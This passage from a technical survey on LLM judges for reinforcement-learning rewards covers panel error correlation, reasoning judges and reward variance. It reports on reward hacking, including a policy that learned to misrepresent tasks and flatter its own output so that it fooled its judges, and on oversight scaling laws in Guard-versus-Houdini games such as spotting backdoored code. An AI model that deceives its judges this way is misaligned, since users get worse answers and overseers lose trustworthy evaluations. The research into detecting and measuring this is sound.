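A panel of different judges might correct mistakes that a single judge keeps repeating. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much a panel adds. Nine leading models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators.

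The judges erred on the same items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli measured a correlation (φ) of 0.391 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96, and a panel of any size would stay below 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

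| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94% accuracy on the main set. Weighting the judges by their accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and predicted accuracy, even when the method had access to the correct labels. Many of these items are ambiguous, and the humans also disagreed about them, which may make the judges' errors more correlated. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a set of preference judgments.

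*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found less overlap. Its ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206 and were worth 3.51 independent ones, so even when all ten agree, they provide only as much evidence as three or four independent judges. Using different models does help, since the average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that started from the same Qwen model and differed only in their training seed.

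Shared errors also lower the best number of verdicts. If the errors in verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of φ, averaging the verdicts can remove only a fraction 1 − φ of the error variance. The remaining fraction φ varies between answers, as quality does, and more answers can average it out if it is unrelated to anything the policy controls. In the example with equal spreads, where a verdict takes a sixteenth of an answer's compute, a φ of 0.39 reduces the best K from 4 to between 2 and 3. If the policy can exploit the shared errors, neither more verdicts nor more answers will help.

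Some judges' verdicts vary very little when a question is repeated. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, asked GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, whether an answer met a single criterion, and asked each question three times. On average, a verdict differed from the consensus of the three 1.27% of the time. A second verdict on the same criterion from a judge this consistent adds almost no information, even if the first was wrong.

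### Scores from token probabilities

Before a language model judge writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the trainer can use these probabilities to calculate an expected score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. If the judge writes the most probable score, both answers get a 7 and GRPO treats them as equal, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Calculating the expected score takes almost no compute because the model has already produced the probabilities.

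In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) call verification "a new scaling axis" and build their method on expected scores. They tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A standard judge gave equal scores to 27% of the pairs it compared. They then measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task.

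| What changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores used, 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Verdicts averaged, 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Criteria judged separately and combined, 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The first comparison probably averages 16 verdicts for every method, since the paper gives its noise measurements for that number. If so, a single verdict using all 20 probabilities (74.7%) was more accurate than 16 verdicts using only the most probable score (73.1%). Going from one verdict to 16 raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and judging three criteria separately raised it by about as much with only three times the judging. This is presumably because the judge makes different mistakes on different criteria but mostly repeats the same mistakes when it gets the same question again.

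A judge that reasons before it scores has usually reached a conclusion by the time it gives the score, so the probabilities reflect little of the uncertainty in its reasoning. This may be why averaging several runs still helped.

When Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using the expected score as the reward instead of a sparse reward reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of only about 1.1. If the alternative is a check of the final answer that takes almost no compute, the expected score saves compute only when judging adds less than 10% to the compute per answer. For a robot-control policy trained with another algorithm, it reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.8.

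### Giving uncertain answers more verdicts

Some answers also get noisier verdicts than others. A judge will score the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" the same way every time, but its scores for an essay on leadership may vary widely. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide a fixed number of verdicts among the answers to keep the largest error in any answer's score as small as possible. This requires the variance of an answer's verdicts divided by their number to be the same for every answer, so the number of verdicts each answer gets should be proportional to their variance.

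Because the variances are unknown at the start, the algorithm first gives every answer the same number of verdicts to estimate them, then sends each further verdict to the answer whose score is least certain. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 answers with 30 stored ratings each from two small judges. They report that it reaches the same worst error as an equal split with about half the verdicts. In their results, 50,000 verdicts under the algorithm matched or beat 100,000 under an equal split in four of eight comparisons, and came fairly close in most of the others.

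These budgets amount to 50 or 100 verdicts per answer, and the warm-up phase alone used 20. In training, the best K is often below 10, so the verdicts would run out during the warm-up. An update that averages over many answers should also minimize the total variance rather than the worst error, which means giving each answer verdicts in proportion to their standard deviation. If the standard deviation for one answer is three times that for another, it should get three times as many verdicts, whereas allocating by variance would give it nine times as many. A practical version for training would have to predict the noise in advance, perhaps from the token probabilities of a first verdict.

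### Dropping answers on which judges disagree

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between judges to decide which answers the policy should learn from. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with GRPO, and judges scored each of its eight answers per question against a list of criteria. The choice of judge alone made a large difference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the untrained policy scored 0.257, and policies each trained with one of five judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339.

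Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. A policy trained on the mean of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores reached 0.307, while policies trained on one judge reached 0.296 and 0.338. The researchers then took the answers on which the two scores were far apart and replaced each answer's reward with the average reward of the rest of its group. This gave those answers, about 5% of the total, an advantage of zero, which removed them from the update and raised the result to 0.347.

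The best result, 0.364, came from using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, combining dropping with expected scores from token probabilities, and giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain. On graduate-level science questions, the same combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The medical gain may also be partly due to chance. In a test of different thresholds on 1,000 of the medical prompts, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. Removing the 2% of answers with the strongest disagreement seems unlikely to do so much harm. The lower score is probably due to variation between training runs, which would then be larger than the gain.

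The method also saves no compute on judging. Every answer needs two verdicts, including the answers that the trainer then discards. On the science questions, it discarded 24% of answers.

### Less than one full verdict per answer

When judging an answer takes at least as much compute as generating it, the formula gives at most one verdict per answer. The trainer then has to reduce the compute used for judging, either by using less for each verdict or by having several answers share one. Leaving some answers unjudged would waste them.

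Yazdani and colleagues use a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. A long list therefore makes judging the slowest part of every training step. Many of these requests do little to distinguish between answers. Depending on the policy and the dataset, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

The method borrows from test theory, which gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A small network predicts both numbers from a criterion's text. After each round of verdicts, the trainer estimates the quality of every answer in the group and picks the criterion that should reveal most about answers of that quality. The estimated quality then serves as the reward, instead of a points total. The table shows the average share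 of criteria that the trained policy, Qwen3.5-4B, satisfied across four datasets.

| Reward | Criteria judged in training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Total of points | all | 73.4% |
| Total of points | random half | 71.1% |
| Estimated quality | all | 74.6% |
| Estimated quality | random half | 73.0% |
| Estimated quality | most informative half | within 0.1 points of 73.4% |

Judging half of the criteria cut judging time by 49% and the time for a whole step by 24% to 29%, which implies that judging had taken about half of each step. The policy scored about 1.2 points lower than with full judging under the same reward, and it matched the ordinary method only because the new reward had raised its score by as much. The new reward did not improve two other policies under full judging, so judging half of the criteria might well have made them score lower than they would with the ordinary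 method. Each result comes from a single training run.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one verdict for a whole group of answers. The policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem for which the trainer has no answer key. The most common answer becomes the candidate, and a verification system tries to prove it correct in Lean. If the proof succeeds, every answer that agrees with the candidate gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. However, searching for a formal proof can take much more compute than a judge's verdict.

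The proof checker is reliable, but language models first have to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation can change its meaning. As a result, 15.5% of the answers the system accepted were wrong, compared with 24.1% for a language model used as the judge. But the system rejected more of the correct answers, 12% compared with 4%.

A failed proof may mean only that the search stopped too soon, so the trainer needs a rule for these cases. Chen and colleagues' rule gives the candidate a slightly negative reward and scores the remaining answers by how common they are among themselves. Suppose five answers are 42, two are 36 and one is 40, and the proof of 42 fails. After GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, 42 has an advantage of almost zero, 36 has +1.2 and 40 has −2.3. If the proof had succeeded, 42 would have had only +0.8. The rule thus promotes an unchecked runner-up more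 strongly than a proven answer, which does harm whenever the rejected candidate was correct.

The policies nevertheless did well. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| One proof attempt per group | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
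| Most common answer, unchecked | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

The 7B policy's tie with the answer key depends on including the tests outside mathematics. On the five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 46.9 over repeated attempts, compared with 48.4 with the answer key, although it scored higher in a separate comparison of single attempts.

The rule for failed proofs helped some models more than others. When Chen and colleagues instead gave all eight answers zero reward after a failed proof, the 7B policy still reached 43.2. The two smaller policies reached only 33.5 and 30.6, close to their results when the most common answer was rewarded without proofs, so for them the rule mattered more than the proofs. When the researchers rewarded the candidate answer despite the failed proof, the 7B policy fell to 34.2, well below its result without proofs. The proofs had filtered out many of the problems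 on which the majority was right, so the majority was wrong more often on those that remained.

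## Larger judges and judges that reason longer

A trainer can put more compute into each verdict, rather than collecting more verdicts, by using a larger judge or by letting the judge reason for longer before it decides. By the formula c_v = 2M(L + V), a 14B judge that only scores a 1,000-token answer takes 28 trillion operations, and an 8B judge that first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 32 trillion. The two options therefore take similar amounts of compute, although writing takes more machine time per operation than reading. Several researchers have compared such judges by the performance of the policies trained with them, and the results often contradict comparisons of the judges' static accuracy.

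### Training a reasoning judge

A judge that outputs only a score learns from answers with known scores. A reasoning judge also needs examples of reasoning, which datasets of human judgments rarely include, so developers often have a stronger model write them. Training the judge to imitate the stronger model's output is called distillation.

The usual training method has two stages, which *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes for a judge of stories. Li and colleagues had more than 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had marked the better one without explaining why. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair twice, once in each order, and wrote out its reasoning. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' and trained the judge to reproduce Gemini's reasoning and verdict.

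In the second stage, the judge learned by reinforcement learning. It judged the remaining pairs, along with new ones on which several strong models agreed. It received a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. This stage raised a 32B judge's agreement with the screenwriters from 63.1% to 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues used the same two stages for judges that score answers from 0 to 9. If s is the known score and ŝ the judge's, the judge's reward in the second stage is

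r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Missing the correct score by 2 points reduces the reward by only 5%, while missing by 9 reduces it to zero. A verdict without a valid score receives −1. Here, the second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly taught the judge to finish its verdicts properly. After distillation, 5 to 10% of verdicts were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself endlessly, and reinforcement learning cut this to less than 1%.

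### Reasoning judges for general requests

Liu and colleagues compared larger judges with reasoning judges in a single setup. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on its scores for answers to general requests. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8B, also learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, but these scores did not affect the rewards.

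Every judge without reasoning led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original policy.

The gold judge's scores for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7B reasoning judge, scores still peaked and then fell, but the peak was higher and the drop smaller than with the 1.7B judge without reasoning.

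The table lists these outcomes alongside each judge's static agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, given criteria | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | rise, then fall |
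| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | keep rising |

Choosing a judge by how often it agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers would have led a trainer to the wrong one. The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the distilled 4B judge did, and it became the most accurate of all when the gold judge supplied a list of criteria for each request, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. The 4B judge also needs less compute. Judging a 1,000-token answer takes it 16 trillion operations if it writes about 1,000 tokens, compared with 28 trillion for the 14B judge.

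The reasoning judges succeeded only when their training included distillation. The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement with the gold judge, but the one trained with reinforcement learning alone led to the same reward hacking as judges without reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning during training.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues ran the gold judge at three levels of reasoning effort and distilled an 8B judge from each. The table also lists the number of operations needed to judge a 1,000-token answer, calculated with the formula.

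| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning | Trillion operations | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 17 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 19 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 32 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards fastest but showed more reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5-7B, and the high-effort judge produced the best on average. Going from low to high effort nearly doubles the compute for a verdict, but going from low to medium adds only 15% because reading the answer accounts for most of the total.

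The best policies, however, had learned to deceive judges rather than write better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently misrepresented the task and praised its own output instead of doing what the user asked. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative-writing tasks, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower.

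These policies therefore hacked their rewards too, but the gold judge did not detect it because the same outputs fooled it. A plausible explanation is that a distilled judge inherits the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learns to fool one also fools the other. A judge without reasoning has different weaknesses, and exploiting them does not raise the gold judge's scores. If so, the experiment shows that a distilled reasoning judge imitates the gold judge more faithfully when a policy is trained against it, but it is not evidence that users would get better answers.

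### Thinking judges for creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen3-32B as the gold judge, using pairs of Reddit stories, to predict which story had more votes. It gives its verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on human-written stories as labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6B to 14B. Answer-only judges learned to output just the verdict. Thinking judges reasoned first and were trained only with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's verdict and gave them no example reasoning to imitate.

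The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO (direct preference optimization). At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts conflicted, the trainer dropped the pair. Otherwise the update made the preferred story more probable and the other less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the policy.

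The gold judge compared stories from every stage of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained with an answer-only judge over the best one trained with a thinking judge.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
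| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and their policies averaged 126 points higher across all eight. The intervals reflect only chance in the gold judge's comparisons, not differences between training runs, because each setting had a single run per type of judge.

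Policies trained with thinking judges also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison, the gold judge's rating of a 4B policy trained with a 4B thinking judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Larger policies peaked sooner. With the 4B thinking judge, the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps.

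More training made the thinking judges more accurate but no better at training policies. A 4B judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

### How much a larger judge adds

Raychev and colleagues found clear gains from larger judges, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4B policy, the best of the five sizes of answer-only judge was 14B. Thinking judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B judge, with a peak rating of 1,507 compared with 1,451.

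They fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best ratings. The formula's slopes give the gain in Elo points for each doubling in size.

| Judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Thinking | 119 | 116 |

The formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs, so it describes those runs but does not reliably predict others. Raychev and colleagues also caution that it does not show the best use of compute. The compute formulas still allow a rough comparison. In online DPO, the policy writes and learns from two answers, the frozen copy reads both, and the judge reads both twice. With an answer-only judge, each prompt therefore takes 20NL of compute for the policy and its copy together, and 8ML for the judge.

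| Policy | Answer-only judge | Compute | Average of five best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1 | 1,467 |
| 4B | 8B | 1.29 | 1,513 |
| 4B | 14B | 1.71 | 1,630 |
| 8B | 4B | 1.71 | 1,645 |

An 8B policy with a 4B judge takes the same number of operations as a 4B policy with a 14B judge, and the two policies' ratings are nearly equal. The smaller policy has the advantage after training, because it takes less compute each time someone uses it and the judge is no longer needed. The observed gain from doubling the judge's size was 46 points, far below the fitted 136, so the slopes are only rough estimates.

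All these ratings depend on the gold judge, so Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies. It preferred the story from the answer-only side in 42 pairs (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). They call the check inconclusive, but it suggests that much of the answer-only advantage is specific to the gold judge. Based on that judge's ratings, the answer-only side should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons. The answer-only policies had also become repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line.

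### Reconciling the results

Differences in how the judges were trained explain part of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues also tried distillation on a 4B judge, but the distilled judge reached only 64.7% static accuracy, compared with 83.2% with reinforcement learning. It imitated reasoning from the ordinary Qwen3-32B, because their gold judge doesn't write any. The two studies therefore agree that a reasoning judge is a poor source of reward without distillation from the gold judge. They still disagree about judges without reasoning, which led to severe reward hacking in one study and held up fairly well in the other.

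The choice of gold judge may explain that difference. In both studies, the judges that did best were the ones most like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answers directly, as did their best judges, which also came from the gold judge's Qwen3 family and were trained by the same method. Raychev and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, in which fine-tuned judges faced with unfamiliar stories may fall back on preferences they share with their original models. They did not test it, but the second judge's much weaker preference is consistent with this explanation.

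The studies also used different algorithms, but the use of pairs instead of scores cannot explain the difference in results, because Liu and colleagues found the same advantage for reasoning when their judges compared answers. The length of training might matter, since the policies trained with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges improved quickly only after 700 steps or more, and Raychev and colleagues' main runs stopped at about 460, although a step covers a different amount of data in each study. The judges' training data may also matter. Raychev and colleagues' judges learned from stories written by people and then judged stories written by a model, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges learned from answers written by language models.

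Creative writing does not seem to inherently favor judges without reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a 72B policy to write stories, once with their 32B reasoning judge and once with a discriminative verifier. Human readers compared the results on 300 new prompts and preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. This evidence avoids the problem of the gold judge, and it shows that a judge distilled from another strong model can be useful to people. But the discriminative verifier was a weak baseline, agreeing with the screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, close to chance, while the reasoning judge agreed on 68.3%. The comparison therefore shows the value of a more accurate judge but can't separate it from the value of reasoning.

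The training recipe and the choice of gold judge are the best-supported explanations, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. A decisive test would be to train distilled reasoning judges and answer-only judges on the same labels and have people rate the resulting policies.

### Why an accurate judge can teach badly

A judge has to rank answers correctly and also give them rewards that differ enough for the policy to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this reward variance, meaning the variance of rewards across the answers the policy is likely to write.

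Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three answers. One judge scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the variance is 1,600 times smaller for the second judge. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

This lower limit is about 12 times higher for the second judge. It applies to real quality as well as to the judge's own scores, and perfect accuracy does not remove it.

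They tested this with a 2.8B policy, using an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained other reward models on that model's preferences, varying the share of training data that came from the policy's own answers. They also made a version of the true measure that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. All rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset | Reward variance |
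|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on the public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True measure | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True measure, scores closer together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The reward model with perfect ranking but compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained models improved the policy faster than the true measure did. After one pass, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because policies trained with the imperfect models stopped improving sooner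 and sometimes got worse.

The best source of reward also depends on the policy. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one that produced the largest real gain differed between policies. A judge can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO does, and this would undo a uniform compression of the scores. Dividing can't help when all answers in a group deserve the same reward, which is common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a 2026 paper, a judge's probabilities tracked a policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as those of a standard judge. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the improvement in the reward only partly carried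 over to the policy.

To explain why their thinking judges did worse, Raychev and colleagues point out that equally accurate judges can produce different updates if they err on different pairs. The update depends on how strongly each pair affects the policy, while static accuracy counts every pair the same. Reward variance does not explain the result, because online DPO uses only which of two answers the judge prefers.

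*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which scoring errors matter. In the paper's simplest model, the push toward an answer equals its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's average reward. A wrong score is usually harmless if the policy almost never writes the answer. A wrong score below the average reward is also usually harmless, because the policy moves away from such answers anyway, unless the answer is in fact among the best. An undeserved low score can even help if the answer is mediocre.

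A more accurate judge can make the policy learn more slowly. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, 20% of the time and the best answer, worth 1, 1% of the time. Everything else is worth −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The push toward each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy settles on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push, and the policy learns it sooner.

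The same mechanism affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the policy, giving half the reward for each could lead it to satisfy only the easier one. Rewarding only full success let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, either method usually worked.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the standard accuracy measure. Their version ignores a ranking error if the worse answers all score below the policy's average reward. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each and checked which measure better predicted the policies' gains. The adjusted version usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gains never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Finding out how well a judge works for training therefore still requires training a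 policy with it.

### When to skip the reasoning

Training a judge to reason also takes more compute. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured how much reasoning helps judges of code, which had to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. One group of judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, and the others could reason for up to 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens during training. The table gives the average share of correct choices on four test sets and the compute used for each step of the judge's training. Random choice would be right 32% of the time.

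| Judge | Short explanation | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.4% ($0.59) | 37.8% ($1.21) | 42.6% ($2.49) | 44.4% ($7.81) |
| 7B | 50.1% ($2.07) | 51.3% ($3.56) | 56.8% ($7.18) | 65.1% ($15.10) |
| 14B | 54.3% ($9.46) | 62.7% ($8.56) | 68.9% ($14.90) | 80.5% ($36.99) |

Long reasoning added 9 points for the smallest judge and 26 for the largest. At similar prices, a larger judge with less reasoning did better than a smaller judge with more. At about $2 per step, the 7B judge with short explanations beat the 1.5B judge with up to 8,192 tokens. At about $15, the 14B judge with up to 8,192 tokens beat the 7B judge with twice that limit. The starting models may explain part of the gain from long reasoning, since the judges with short explanations began from a different version of Qwen2.5.

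Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend the 7B judge with short explanations for low budgets. With a larger budget, there is little reason to skip the reasoning, because training a reasoning judge on a fixed set of good and bad judgments costs less than having it write new ones at every step. A 14B judge trained this way averaged 73.9% at $7.09 per step.

Reasoning also made judges more accurate on programs with changes that might mislead them, but only when they reasoned at length. The 14B judge's accuracy on these programs rose from 54% with short explanations to 84% with the longest reasoning. The 7B judge's accuracy fell from 52% to 44% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and reached 65% only with a limit of 16,384.

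None of these judges was used to train a policy. Venkatkrishna and colleagues considered policy training too expensive and too dependent on the policy, so they instead measured how well each judge could rank a whole list of programs. Longer reasoning also improved the ranking, raising the 14B judge's score from 29 to 52 on a scale where 100 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. These scores are weak evidence of the judges' value as sources of reward, because static results have often failed to predict training results. The misleading programs were also fixed in advance, whereas training keeps pushing a policy toward new ways of fooling its judge. The results are more informative about using judges to select answers. When the judges chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems, the best judge succeeded on 24.8%, close to the 26.2% achievable by running the programs.

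A judge can also reason only on hard cases. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives a verdict with its first token and reasons only if its confidence is low. If an 8B judge reasoned for 1,000 tokens on one answer in five, judging a 1,000-token answer would take an average of 19 trillion operations, compared with 32 trillion if it reasoned on every answer. But a judge can be confident and wrong, like the discriminative verifier that gave the faulty cable-bill answer a score of 0.999. A policy that finds such an error would get its reward without triggering the reasoning that might have caught it.

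## What happens when the judge is weaker than the policy

A policy improves during training while its judge usually stays frozen. A judge that starts out as strong as the policy can therefore become the weaker of the two, meaning it would solve fewer of the problems itself. This is hard to avoid at the frontier, because a company training its best model has no better one to use as the judge. Elsewhere, using a weaker judge saves compute. In the earlier example of a 32B policy that writes 4,000-token answers, an 8B judge that writes 1,000 tokens takes 7% of the compute, while a 32B judge that also writes 1,000 tokens takes 24%.

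### The gap account and the judge account

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) distinguishes two explanations of how fast and how deeply a policy learns to fool its judge. On the gap account, both depend on the difference in capability between the policy and the judge, so the same judge becomes easier to fool as the policy improves. On the judge account, both depend on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) endorse the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

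The two accounts imply different budgets. If the gap account is right, a developer who doubles the size of the policy needs a judge about twice as large to hold hacking at the same level, and judging takes the same share of compute as before. If the judge account is right, the developer can keep the old judge without more hacking. Keeping the 8B judge for a 64B policy would then cut judging's share of compute from 7% to 4%.

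An experiment that only weakens the judge can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap between judge and policy at the same time. Distinguishing them requires changing the policy while keeping the same judge, or comparing pairings for which the two accounts make opposite predictions.

The gap account has a formal version. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, E_G for the Guard and E_H for the Houdini, and the Guard's chance of winning is

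1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard wins half of its games against an equally rated opponent, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

A model's rating in one game depends in turn on its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that the rating is flat at first, when the model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and is flat again once more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. On the rising part, let m_G and m_H be the slopes for the Guard and the Houdini, and g and h their general abilities. Then

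E_H − E_G = constant + m_H × h − m_G × g

If the slopes are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap h − g. If m_H is zero, the outcome depends only on the Guard's ability, which is the judge account. The formula therefore allows for both accounts, and the slopes determine which one holds in a given game. Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games.

| Game | Guard's task | Guard's rating as ability grows | Houdini's rating as ability grows | Success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead |
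|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the hidden killer among the players | rises | rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the right side of an argument | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
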